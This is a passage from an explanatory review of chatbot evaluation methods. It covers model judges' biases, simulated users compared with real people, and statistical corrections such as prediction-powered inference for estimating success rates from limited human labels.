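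As judges, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 agreed with Chatbot Arena's visitors on more than 80% of the votes without ties, but a small experiment by Zheng and colleagues found a fault that this figure doesn't show. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the items, and inserted the reworded items before the originals. The new answers were longer but contained no new information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.

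### Questions the judge cannot answer

A model judge without the right answer has to grade a reply by how it sounds. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025) centers on this problem and finds that judges are less reliable about correctness on questions they can't answer themselves.

A model judge can misgrade an answer to a problem that it can solve itself. In one example from the MT-Bench study, a man buys five novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. GPT-4 gave the correct total of $280 when asked to solve the problem. But when grading a reply that gave $295, it calculated the three subtotals correctly, added them up to $295, and judged the reply accurate.

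GPT-4 judged pairs of replies to ten maths problems, seeing each pair in both orders, and accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. When the researchers told it to solve each problem before judging, it still often copied a mistake from the replies, but it accepted a wrong answer in only 6 cases. They then had it solve each problem without seeing the replies and gave it that solution as a reference answer, which cut the number to 3.

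Current models would have no trouble with these sums. But the last remedy works only if the model can find the answer on its own, and no model can work out the ferry company's rule on dogs by reasoning, so someone at the company has to supply it.

High overall agreement can easily hide a judge's weakness on a small share of messages. Suppose 90% of test messages need only common sense, and the judge agrees with people on 95% of them. The other 10% depend on a company rule, and on those the judge agrees with people 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Its overall agreement is still 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%.

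### What a validation study for a new chatbot needs

The replies must come from the systems that the developer wants to compare. Good agreement on other chatbots, or on a mixture of strong and very weak ones, is weak evidence that the judge will agree with human raters in a close contest between two particular bots. The messages should be a random sample and resemble those that real users will send. Developers may want to add cases in which mistakes are rare but serious, such as questions about medical emergencies on board. They should report these cases separately or weight them down to their real frequency, and should not let the judge alone choose which cases to add.

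At least two people should rate each reply independently. Otherwise, the developer can't measure how often people agree on the task and has to borrow a rate from a study of something else. The raters shouldn't be the people who built the chatbot, and they need to know the subject or be able to check it. At the ferry company, that means the timetable, the rules and the booking system. If the question is whether passengers find the replies helpful, the raters should include passengers. If the raters discuss their disagreements afterwards, the developer should keep their first verdicts, because agreement reached in discussion doesn't show how often people agree on their own.

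Raters shouldn't know which system wrote a reply, and they should see the replies in random order. They shouldn't see the judge's verdict or explanation until they have given their own verdict. The developer also has to set aside some of the human verdicts, without looking at them, for the final check. If it rewrites the judge's instructions until the judge agrees with 100 human verdicts, it can no longer use those 100 to measure how good the judge is.

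Finally, the developer should report separately for each system how many good replies the judge rejected, how many bad ones it accepted, and how often the raters disagreed with each other. Breaking down the same results by type of question would reveal whether the judge guesses about company rules. With enough verdicts, the developer can use the judge's error rates to correct the judge's scores.

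## Simulated users compared with real people

Before human raters or model judges can evaluate a new chatbot, someone has to hold conversations with it. Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026) reject fixed user messages in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* because a stored transcript follows only one of many possible conversations.

Stored transcripts are especially bad at testing whether a bot can recover from a misunderstanding. Suppose the ferry company's bot writes that a passenger "can transfer to the 18:00 sailing", and she thinks it has already moved her booking. A good bot would notice the mistake from her next message and correct it. But in a stored transcript, her next message was a reply to another bot's clearer wording, so it shows no confusion, and the test doesn't detect a fault that would have made her miss her ferry.

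A simulated user, as in MEDAL and Dialogue-SWEBench, can respond to what the chatbot wrote. The results then depend on how closely the simulated user behaves like the people who will use the chatbot.

### How to build a simulated passenger

A simulated user is usually a general-purpose model with written instructions that give it a goal, a persona, some facts to hold back until they become relevant, and a rule for when to stop. Holding facts back is essential because a chatbot that received all of them at the start could finish the task without a conversation.

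Chong and colleagues write the persona and the task separately so they can change one and keep the other. Before each message, their simulated user writes a private note on what the bot has just said and what remains to be done. It ends the conversation when the bot has completed every part of the task. Conversations are also limited to 8 or 15 turns, depending on the benchmark.

The ferry company might simulate a passenger who missed the noon boat and wants to travel this evening. She is in a hurry and writes short messages. She knows her booking number and has a dog that is not on the booking, but mentions the dog only if the bot asks about changes. She stops when she has a confirmed place or a clear refusal, or after eight messages.

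The passenger writes that she has missed the boat, and the bot asks for her booking number. When she gives it, the bot offers her the 18:00 sailing for €15 and asks whether anything about the booking has changed. She mentions the dog, the bot adds a pet place and confirms, and she ends the conversation. A worse bot would have confirmed the sailing without asking about changes, and a check of the booking would show no place for the dog. But if the simulated passenger mentions the dog in her first message, both bots pass.

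### Simulated students and writers

For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations between 107 crowd workers and nine assistants. The workers either solved a maths problem with the assistant as their tutor or wrote a document with its help, then rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then simulated the workers in new conversations and also rated the assistants. For each task, the researchers divided the results into 27 groups, by assistant and by the difficulty of the problem or the type of document, and compared GPT-4o's ratings with the workers'.

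With basic instructions, the rank correlation between the simulated users' results and the workers' ratings was 0.61 in tutoring and 0.55 in writing. Detailed profiles of the workers, including their message length and how they gave feedback, raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70. A simulated conversation using a profile cost about 10 cents, compared with more than $5 for one with a person.

The judge accounts for part of the remaining mismatch. When GPT-4o rated the workers' own conversations, its ratings correlated with the workers' ratings at 0.83 in tutoring and 0.89 in writing. Replacing the workers with simulated users therefore reduced accuracy only a little further in tutoring but quite a lot in writing.

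These results are encouraging, but they may not hold for a new chatbot. GPT-4o derived each profile from that worker's real conversation, and a company without users has no such conversations. The profile may also hint at the rating the worker gave, because a worker who complained often may have done so because the assistant was bad. On writing tasks, the workers rated all the assistants about equally except for two small Phi-3 models, so the correlation may mostly show that the simulation could tell these two from the rest.

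People also got different results with the same assistant. In 34 cases, two workers had the same tutor for the same maths problem, and in 35% of these only one got the right answer. A test with one standard simulated user would miss this variation.

### Customers in four countries

τ-bench is a benchmark of customer service tasks in which an assistant uses software tools to change orders or flight bookings. A program checks whether the database ends up in the correct state, so the score does not depend on a judge's taste. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, replaced its simulated customer with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They recruited about 40 people for each of nine groups, except for one group of 22. Each person did four of 18 shopping tasks, with GPT-4o as the assistant.

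The researchers first ran every task five times with GPT-4o as the customer. They then chose three tasks at each level of success, from none of the five runs to all five, so the simulated customers' average was 50%. American participants succeeded 45.2% of the time, close to that average, but they succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at the tasks where the simulated customer had always failed, and in only 39.0% where it had succeeded in three runs out of five.

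To keep such errors from cancelling out, Seshadri and colleagues calculated a *calibration error*,

E = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|,

where hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with people and with simulated customers at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. For the American participants, E was 15.1 percentage points.

Chance probably explains some of this error. An assistant that completes a task 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing five runs in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). So the tasks with no successes would probably look easier on a second set of runs, even with the same simulated customer. This effect can't explain why the error differed between groups of people, because the researchers compared every group with the same simulated results.

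| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |

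The match between simulated users and real people was worst for speakers of African American Vernacular English and, among the younger participants, equally bad for Indians. The difference in success between the two American dialect groups remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. However, the researchers had recruited Black speakers of African American Vernacular English and white speakers of the other dialect, so the groups may differ in more than dialect. The differences in success between countries could be due to chance.

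The assistant's success rate also depended on which model played the customer. Across all 115 shopping tasks, the same assistant succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% of the time with Sonnet 4.5. A company that updates its simulated customer between two tests could mistake the resulting rise in success rate for an improvement in its bot.

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulated customers. The study may have caused some of the human errors, because a participant working from a script can overlook a detail that a real passenger is unlikely to forget, such as having a dog with her. The success rates with people may therefore be somewhat too low.

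### How simulated customers behave differently

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested GPT-5.2 as the assistant on all 165 τ-bench tasks, with 451 people and with 31 simulated users. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, up to 77.8%. The researchers describe simulation as an "easy mode" for the assistant.

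| Feature of the user's messages | People | Simulated users | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Polite wording | 19.9% | 39.2% | Seshadri and colleagues |
| Very short | 29.0% | 1.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Contains a question | 9.8% | 18.8% | Seshadri and colleagues |
| Average length in tutoring | 15.5 words | 87.6 words | Dou and colleagues |

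The simulated users in the rows from Zhou and colleagues are GPT-4o, and those in the last row had no profile.

Simulated users make a chatbot's job easier, most obviously by giving complete information at the start. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a simulated customer who opens with her full name, email address, order number and order date, so the bot never has to ask for them. A real customer just asks for help with a return. Simulated users may also know too much. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites earlier work in which simulated participants answered questions more accurately than people.

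Simulated users' cooperation and persistence also tend to raise scores. When something goes wrong, a simulated customer often suggests another way of looking up the order, which gives the assistant a second chance. Real customers more often blame the assistant. The counts behind this comparison are approximate, because Zhou and colleagues searched all messages for certain words and did not check which messages followed a mistake.

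A simulated customer's politeness probably affects ratings of the conversation more than it affects whether the customer succeeds. In *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), simulated customers with different personalities used the same assistants. The anxious and the sceptical customers each succeeded 38% of the time, but a model's ratings of their satisfaction differed by 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. Changing the mix of personalities could therefore change an assistant's satisfaction score even if the assistant stayed the same.

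Some faults in simulated users lower a chatbot's score rather than raise it. Zhou and colleagues tested four small models that other researchers had trained to behave like users or people in general, and all four produced lower success rates than real people did. Zhou's team attributes this to the models' difficulty in following the task. A low score therefore doesn't show that a simulated user is realistic.

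These differences arise partly because developers train most language models to be helpful assistants. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) describes how models fall back into that role when they should be playing someone else. Better instructions may not be enough to prevent this. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to copy the habits they had observed in people and tested it on 50 tasks. Some habits became more realistic, but overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index, and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

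### Model size, training and conversation length

*DialogueForge* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested how a model's size and training affect its ability to pass for a human user. Each conversation began with a real user's first message. The model under test wrote the user's later messages, and GPT-4o mini played the chatbot. GPT-4o then judged whether the supposed human was an AI. The pass rate is the share of conversations in which GPT-4o found no sign that it was.

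Larger models generally did better, though the 70-billion-parameter Llama did worse than the 8-billion one. In conversations of six messages, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed more than 90% of the time, while Mistral-7B passed 27% and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 35%. Fine-tuning on conversations from a different dataset helped all three small models, and on one set of conversations it raised Mistral-7B's pass rate from 23% to 69%.

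Pass rates fell when the conversations grew from six messages to twelve. GPT-4o lost only 6 percentage points, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama fell from 73% to 27%. Some of this drop is expected, because a single suspicious message is enough to fail and the model writes two user messages in a six-message conversation but five in a twelve-message one. If each of Llama's messages had been equally likely to seem suspicious, its pass rate would have fallen to 0.73^(5/2), or about 45%. The actual rate was much lower, so its later messages were probably less convincing.

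These results show which writing a model judge classifies as human, and the researchers had not yet compared its verdicts with people's. On one of the datasets, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed slightly more often than the real users, which is a reason to doubt the measure. Two other judges gave similar results, but they could make the same errors as GPT-4o in recognizing human writing. Zhu and colleagues also found that many simulated conversations reached the limit before the task was finished. In a test of a chatbot, this could lower the score even if the bot did nothing wrong.

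*AutoSim* (2026) provides better evidence for training simulators on data from real users, in this case people who search for information through conversation. A classifier could easily tell the prompted simulator from real users, whatever instructions the simulator was given, with a score of at least 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. After fine-tuning, the score was 0.45. Fine-tuning also made the evaluation more accurate. The prompted simulator had got a relevant passage on 57% of the turns where real users found nothing relevant.

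A simulated user that sounds human may still rank systems badly. In *SimEval-IR*, Zerhoudi (2026) found almost no correlation (0.09) between how well simulated search users fooled a classifier and how well they ranked search systems. A company that wants to compare two bots should therefore check whether its simulated passengers and some real ones prefer the same bot. If it has some real conversations, it can also use the method in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), which gives the simulated user the same task as each real user and compares the two conversations on eight features, including length, emotion and errors.

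### Experts and beginners

Chong and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's score depends on the user's expertise. Their expert user gave clear and complete answers, while the non-expert was vague and left out important details. GPT-4.1 simulated both users and judged which parts of each task the assistant had completed.

On the easier airline tasks, Mistral Nemo completed an average of 87% of the required steps with the expert and 49% with the non-expert, while GPT-4o mini completed 70% and 61%. Mistral Nemo was therefore the better assistant for experts, but GPT-4o mini was better for non-experts. Unlike these two models, GPT-4o did slightly better with the non-expert than with the expert. The exact order of the models is uncertain because the researchers used only 21 airline tasks in all, although they ran each task 20 times.

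A company that tests only with well-informed passengers could choose the wrong bot. Testers can also miss the problem if they look only at a bot's best results. In the best of its 20 attempts, GPT-4o mini got equally far with both users but needed more turns with the non-expert.

Human checkers found errors in 6% to 12% of the simulated users' behaviour, mostly failures to follow instructions. But a simulated beginner can follow its instructions and still be unrealistic. Chong and colleagues told their simulated beginners always to leave something out, whereas real beginners may be vague about one thing and precise about another. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) found that prompted simulators stick to their personas more closely than real people do.

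Bodhwani and colleagues replaced τ²-bench's default simulated customer with six personas that differed in patience, cooperativeness and assertiveness, and average success fell from 0.47 to 0.27. The personas revealed failures that the default customer had hidden, but without a comparison with real customers, nobody can say which figure is more realistic.

### One model family in every role

If the ferry company's teacher model also simulates the passengers and judges the conversations, the student model could benefit both from passengers who write in a familiar way and from a judge that tends to score its style highly. None of the studies discussed here isolates the effect of using one model in all three roles.

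The closest study is *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of assistants that includes 38 conversational tasks. Claude normally plays both the user and the judge. The researchers replaced Claude in both roles, first with Gemini and then with GPT. They reran every conversation each time because the original user's behaviour would still have affected the results if a new judge had only marked the old transcripts. The table shows how many tasks each assistant passed in all three of its attempts.

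| Assistant | Claude as user and judge | Gemini as user and judge | GPT as user and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26 | 24 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25 | 22 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 23 | 21 | 18 |

Claude came first every time, though twice by only one task. When GPT took over as both simulated user and judge, GPT lost 5 tasks, Claude lost 7 and Gemini lost 12, which could be a sign of family preference. But when Gemini took over both roles, Gemini lost 3 tasks and the others lost 2 each. With so few tasks, these differences are weak evidence either way. The experiment also changed the user and the judge together, so it can't separate their effects. None of the assistants was trained on another's outputs for the experiment.

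Other studies provide partial evidence. In *Lost in Simulation*, GPT-4o as the assistant had a success rate of 67.8% when GPT-4o also played the customer, near the bottom of the range for four customer models. Bodhwani and colleagues compared a judge's ranking of 25 versions of 14 models with a ranking based on an automatic check of whether the task was done. The correlation was 0.94 when Claude played the customers and 0.93 when GPT did. This suggests that the judge's ranking is reliable when assistants differ greatly, but when two were close, the judge rated the less successful one higher 31% of the time. The judge was a Claude model, and it also favoured Claude assistants by 0.75 points out of 7 compared with a GPT judge.

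*Enjoy Your Talk* (2026) requires the simulated user, the judge and the tested model to come from different model families, but its own evaluation didn't meet this requirement. Gemini 3.1 Pro was both user and judge, and Gemini models were among the 17 tested. The researchers checked their results with a different judge, but this can't show whether the simulated user had helped one of the models.

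To isolate the effect, a company could train one copy of its student model on Claude's conversations and another on GPT's. Each copy would talk to passengers played by Claude and by GPT, and Claude and GPT would both judge every conversation. If the copy trained on Claude's conversations did especially well with Claude's passengers under both judges, familiarity with the user's style would be a likely cause. If its advantage appeared only when Claude was the judge, preference leakage would be more likely. Adding some real passengers would show which results were closest to the truth. Simulated users from several model families could not replace real passengers, even if their results agreed, because models can share the same errors. *Wrong Together* (2026) examines this problem.

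### When simulation is the better choice

Simulated users let the company repeat a test under nearly the same conditions. A simulated passenger with the same goal, persona and hidden facts can talk to both the old bot and the new one. A real passenger would remember the first conversation, and a different person would have a different temperament. The simulated conversations still vary, so the company needs several runs of each. In *Lost in Simulation*, the standard deviation of the overall success rate across three runs was between 1.2 and 3.5 percentage points.

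Simulated users are also good for testing rare situations. In *SIT-Eval*, Mussabayev, Zavertyaev and colleagues (2026) tested maths tutors with a simulated student who chose among nine kinds of behaviour, including getting distracted, with equal probability. In 900 student messages, such a test contains about 100 examples of each kind. If only one real message in 100 showed a distracted student, 900 real messages would contain about nine examples. The developer then has to weight the simulated results by how often each behaviour occurs in real use, as with the added cases in a validation study.

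Simulation also allows tests that would be dangerous with people, such as checking whether a counselling bot makes a crisis worse. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) uses simulated users with hidden adversarial goals to look for harmful effects of chatbots. The ferry company can test how its bot responds to a passenger with chest pain before any real passenger depends on the answer. If the bot tells the simulated passenger to wait until the ship docks, the company has found a serious fault, even if her wording was unrealistic. A good answer is weaker evidence, because a real passenger might describe the pain less clearly.

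For ordinary use, Zhou and colleagues recommend first using simulated users to compare many systems, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking stays the same.

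## How many human judgements are needed

A developer who pays people to mark replies wants to know the smallest number of human judgements needed. Without any, nobody can tell how far the model judge's scores are from the truth, because the judge's error rates can't be worked out from the scores alone.

### One score and three unknowns

A judge's *sensitivity*, q₁, is the share of good replies that it accepts. Its *specificity*, q₀, is the share of bad replies that it rejects. Let t be the chatbot's true success rate, the share of its replies that people would accept. The judge accepts q₁ of the good replies and wrongly accepts 1 − q₀ of the bad ones, so over many replies it accepts a share

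p = q₁t + (1 − q₀)(1 − t) = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)t + 1 − q₀.

Suppose q₀ is 0.7 and q₁ is 0.9, so p = 0.6t + 0.3. A bot that always fails scores 30%, and a bot that always succeeds scores 90%. The score is right only for a bot with a true success rate of 75%. It is too high for worse bots and too low for better ones. It also shrinks differences between bots, so a true gap of ten points shows up as six.

The developer observes p but doesn't know t, q₀ or q₁. Very different combinations give the same score:

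| True success rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 90% | 50% | 66% |
| 60% | 90% | 70% | 66% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 66% |

Having the judge mark another 10,000 replies would make the 66% more precise, but all three rows would remain possible.

Even if the developer knows that the judge agrees with people 85% of the time, the judge's score can be up to 15 points too high or too low, as Dorner, Nastl and Hardt show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024). In the worst case, the judge could therefore rank two systems in the wrong order when they are almost 30 points apart.

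### A ranking that comes out backwards

The error rates can also differ between systems, for instance because of preference leakage. Suppose the ferry company's current bot, system A, succeeds 60% of the time, and its new student, system B, 50%. The judge accepts 90% of good replies from either. It rejects 70% of A's bad replies but only 50% of B's, because B writes like a relative of the judge. The judge's scores are then

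- A: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.66
- B: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

so the worse bot wins. If the company knows the error rates, it can solve the formula for t:

t = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

When each is corrected with its own error rates, A scores (0.66 − 0.3)/0.6 = 0.60 and B scores (0.70 − 0.5)/0.4 = 0.50, which are the true values.

Suppose the company tries to save money by pooling human labels from both bots. The pool contains equally many bad replies from each, so the company finds a specificity of 0.6 and uses it for both. A's corrected rate is (0.66 − 0.4)/0.5 = 0.52 and B's is (0.70 − 0.4)/0.5 = 0.60. The order is still wrong, and B's lead has grown from four points to eight. A shared correction can't fix the order because it subtracts the same amount from both scores and divides both by the same positive number, so the company needs enough human labels from each bot to correct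 its score separately.

This also happens with real models. In Fiedler (2026), *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Mistral Large judged the answers of two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to exam questions from MMLU-Pro. In biology, Gemma was really 4.8 points better. These are the estimates of its lead, with 95% intervals:

| Method | Gemma's lead in points | Interval |
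|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One correction for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| A separate correction for each | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate for each | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong result much worse. Separate corrections removed the false certainty but left an interval too wide to be useful. Only prediction-powered inference, explained below, identified the right winner, but it overestimated the lead.

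The judge was too poor. Youden's J, defined as q₀ + q₁ − 1, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. It was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between them. However, a shared correction can mislead even when that difference is small. In mathematics, the two values of J were close enough for chance to explain the difference, and the two models were almost equally good, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

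The exam questions had known answers, so these results may not carry over to conversations. The algebra still applies to conversations, and there is no reason to expect a judge's error rates to be more stable when replies differ in tone and length as well as content.

### Estimating the judge's error rates

To estimate q₀ and q₁, a developer has people mark a *calibration sample*, a set of replies that the judge has also marked. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) put the estimated rates into the formula for t above. The formula comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen used it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

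The corrected rate is itself uncertain, since the error rates come from a limited sample. In a slightly simplified form, the 95% interval of Lee and colleagues extends this far on either side of the estimate:

1.96 × √[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + t² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Here n is the number of replies that only the judge has marked, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good replies in the calibration sample. The first term under the root shrinks as the judge marks more replies, which is cheap. The other two shrink only when people mark more. Because of the division by J, the interval also becomes very wide when the judge is poor. (The full version adds a few imaginary verdicts to each count, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples.)

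In simulations with 1,000 test replies and 200 calibration replies, this interval contained the true success rate about 95% of the time, as it should. An ordinary interval around the judge's raw score almost never contained it, except near the few success rates at which the raw score is accurate.

In one example, where the judge has the same error rates as for system A and accepts 30% of replies, Lee and colleagues report that a calibration sample of about 200 labelled replies, half good and half bad, gives an interval shorter than 0.1. This case is unusually easy because the corrected success rate is 0 and the part of the interval that would fall below 0 is cut off. Even so, the full formula gives a length of about 0.13 for these numbers, so 200 labels may be too few. For system A itself, which has a true success rate of 60%, an interval of length 0.1 takes about 560 labels.

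If the company ignored the judge and had people mark a random sample of A's replies, it would need about 370 labels. In this case, estimating the judge's errors takes more human work than measuring success directly, so using the judge with this method is worse than not using it.

If a judge is right about 90% of good replies and 90% of bad ones, the corrected estimate is more precise than the same number of human labels alone whenever the true success rate is between 17% and 83%. If both figures are below about 85%, human labels alone are always better. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on Chatbot Arena comparisons that involved Alpaca. None was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone, though the strongest came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which they consider an easier task. The Chatbot Arena results may understate the judges'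 accuracy, because a single visitor's vote is a noisy standard.

Correction can also make a ranking worse. It helped with Gemini 3 Flash, whose raw scores for the six models in the same data never gave the same order as the human votes in 100 random splits. Its corrected scores did so in 37. But GPT-4.1's raw scores matched the human order in 86 splits, and correcting them with a tenth of the data as the calibration sample reduced this to 46. GPT-4.1 had little bias to remove, so the correction mostly added noise. With 40% of the data used for calibration, the corrected scores matched the human order in 75 splits and the raw scores in 61.

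### Prediction-powered inference

The correction above uses human labels only to learn about the judge, although they are also direct evidence of how good the chatbot is. *Prediction-powered inference* uses them for both. Its estimate is

human average + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled replies − judge's average on labelled replies).

Suppose people accept 61% of 200 labelled replies. The judge accepts 68% of the same replies, but only 66% of 5,000 unlabelled ones. The labelled replies were apparently slightly better than average, so the estimate should be somewhat lower than 61%. How much lower depends on the weight λ. The estimate is 59% with λ = 1, 60% with λ = 0.5, and 61% with λ = 0, where the judge has no influence. The method picks the weight that gives the most precise result, so with enough labels a bad judge does little harm.

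The judge's usefulness depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and the human ones. With unlimited judge verdicts, m human labels are as useful as about m/(1 − ρ²) human labels without the judge. For system A, ρ² is 0.39, so 200 labels are as useful as about 325. For student B, ρ² is 0.19, so 200 labels are as useful as about 250.

The table shows roughly how many human labels each bot in the example needs for an interval of five points on either side, if judge verdicts cost nothing:

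| Method | System A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 370 | 380 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 230 | 310 |
| Correction with estimated error rates | 560 | 1,630 |

With 200 labels per bot, the company could estimate the difference between A and B to within about 10 points using human labels alone, 8 using prediction-powered inference and 17 using the other correction. The true difference is 10 points, so even the best method would only just detect it. The margin of error could be smaller if both bots answered the same messages, since some messages are hard for any bot. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels with any of the three methods.

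The advantage of Lee and colleagues' correction is that it still works if the calibration sample and the test have different shares of good replies, as long as q₀ and q₁ are the same in both. Say only 30% of the replies in the calibration sample are good, perhaps because it comes from an earlier version of system A. The judge accepts 48% of the sample, which is 18 points too high. In the real test, where 60% of the replies are good, it accepts 66%, which is only 6 points too high. Prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 would subtract 18 points from 66% and arrive at 48%, while Lee and colleagues' correction would arrive at the correct 60%. A company that tests the same bot every month could therefore reuse an old calibration sample, but only if the bot's style hasn't changed, because a change in style would also change the judge's error rates.

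Prediction-powered inference has worked on real data, though the data came from product search, not dialogue. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) used 30 human-labelled queries to estimate how many of a search engine's top four results were relevant. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's verdicts on 60,000 other queries reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about what 48 human-labelled queries would have given on their own. Using 3,000 queries instead of 60,000 gave nearly the same precision, so the number of human labels soon became the main limit on precision. In a separate test on a working search system, 100 human labels were enough to rank three versions in an order that a later trial with real customers confirmed.

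### A tie that was really an improvement

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, a free software package that applies prediction-powered inference to common statistical tests. In one example, a student has built an AI coach for job interviews and wants its written feedback to be plainer. The student adds style rules to the coach's instructions, runs the old and new versions on 60 practice interviews, and uses a model judge to score the feedback out of 25.

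The judge's scores show no clear difference between the versions. The new version scores 0.08 points lower, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98. The student then marks 15 randomly chosen pieces of feedback from each version without knowing which version produced them. After the judge's scores are corrected using these marks, the new version scores 1.43 points higher, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The judge had been giving higher scores to longer feedback, and the new version's plainer feedback was shorter.

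The example applies real style rules but uses synthetic scores. Arawjo included a true improvement of 1.5 points and gave the judge a preference for length that almost exactly cancelled it. The example therefore shows that the method can recover a hidden effect, but not how often real judges hide one. Fifteen labels per version are also usually less adequate than the example suggests, because this judge tracked quality closely apart from its one bias.

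The judge would have passed the usual check, because its agreement with the student's marks was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, tests on raw judge scores most often reported false differences between systems when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90. An accurate judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias towards one system shows up as statistically significant.

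Arawjo advises at least 30 human labels for each system and sets an absolute minimum of 15. These numbers are needed for the statistics to work properly, but they don't guarantee a useful answer. With 30 yes-or-no labels and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 18 points either way. If using the judge makes those 30 labels as informative as 45, the margin is still about 15 points. Arawjo also considers a judge worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and not worth using if it is below 0.2. By this rule, the ferry company's judge falls just short for system A, at 0.39, and isn't worth using for student B, at 0.19.

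### Why a weaker judge saves at most half the labels

Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no debiasing method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many replies the judge marks.

The theorem assumes that every verdict, human or model, is a yes or a no, and that the human labels cover a random sample of the replies. The method must be unbiased, meaning right on average, and may use only the verdicts, not the content of the messages. The judge must agree with the human verdicts at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. This last condition compares skill at judging with skill at the task, so it makes most sense when the two are about equally hard.

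The first step of the proof shows that no unbiased method of this kind can beat prediction-powered inference with the best weight. The limit then depends only on ρ². The second step shows that ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so these methods can at most halve the number of human labels needed for a given precision.

An example shows where the 0.5 comes from. Suppose a chatbot gets 90 of 100 replies right. A judge that is no more accurate than the chatbot makes at least 10 mistakes in marking them. At best, it catches all 10 bad replies and wrongly rejects 10 good ones. The 80 replies it accepts are then all good, and people would learn nothing by marking them. But the 20 it rejects are half good and half bad, so its verdict on them is no better than a coin toss.

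The variance of the human verdicts is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Once the judge's verdict is known, only the rejected fifth of the answers remains uncertain. The variance within that fifth is 0.25, so the average remaining variance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Knowing the judge's verdict removes 44% of the variance, so each human label is worth 0.09/0.05 = 1.8 labels without the judge. As the chatbot approaches perfection, this figure approaches 2 from below.

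The saving is much smaller if the judge misses the bot's errors. For example, a judge might mark yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and the bot might be right whenever the judge is, and sometimes when the judge is wrong. The judge then accepts every wrong answer the bot gives, and a human label is worth at most 1.125 labels used without the judge. Better bots also get lower raw scores in this case. If the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, a bot that gets those and 5 more right differs from the judge on 5 questions and scores 95, while a bot that gets 10 more right scores 90.

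In experiments, model judges mostly saved fewer human labels than the theoretical limit allows. On MT-Bench, using GPT-4 as the judge cut the number of human labels needed by less than half for all six chatbots. On MMLU with ordinary yes-or-no verdicts, judges cut the number by more than half only when the strongest models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

#### A strong judge and a student that improves

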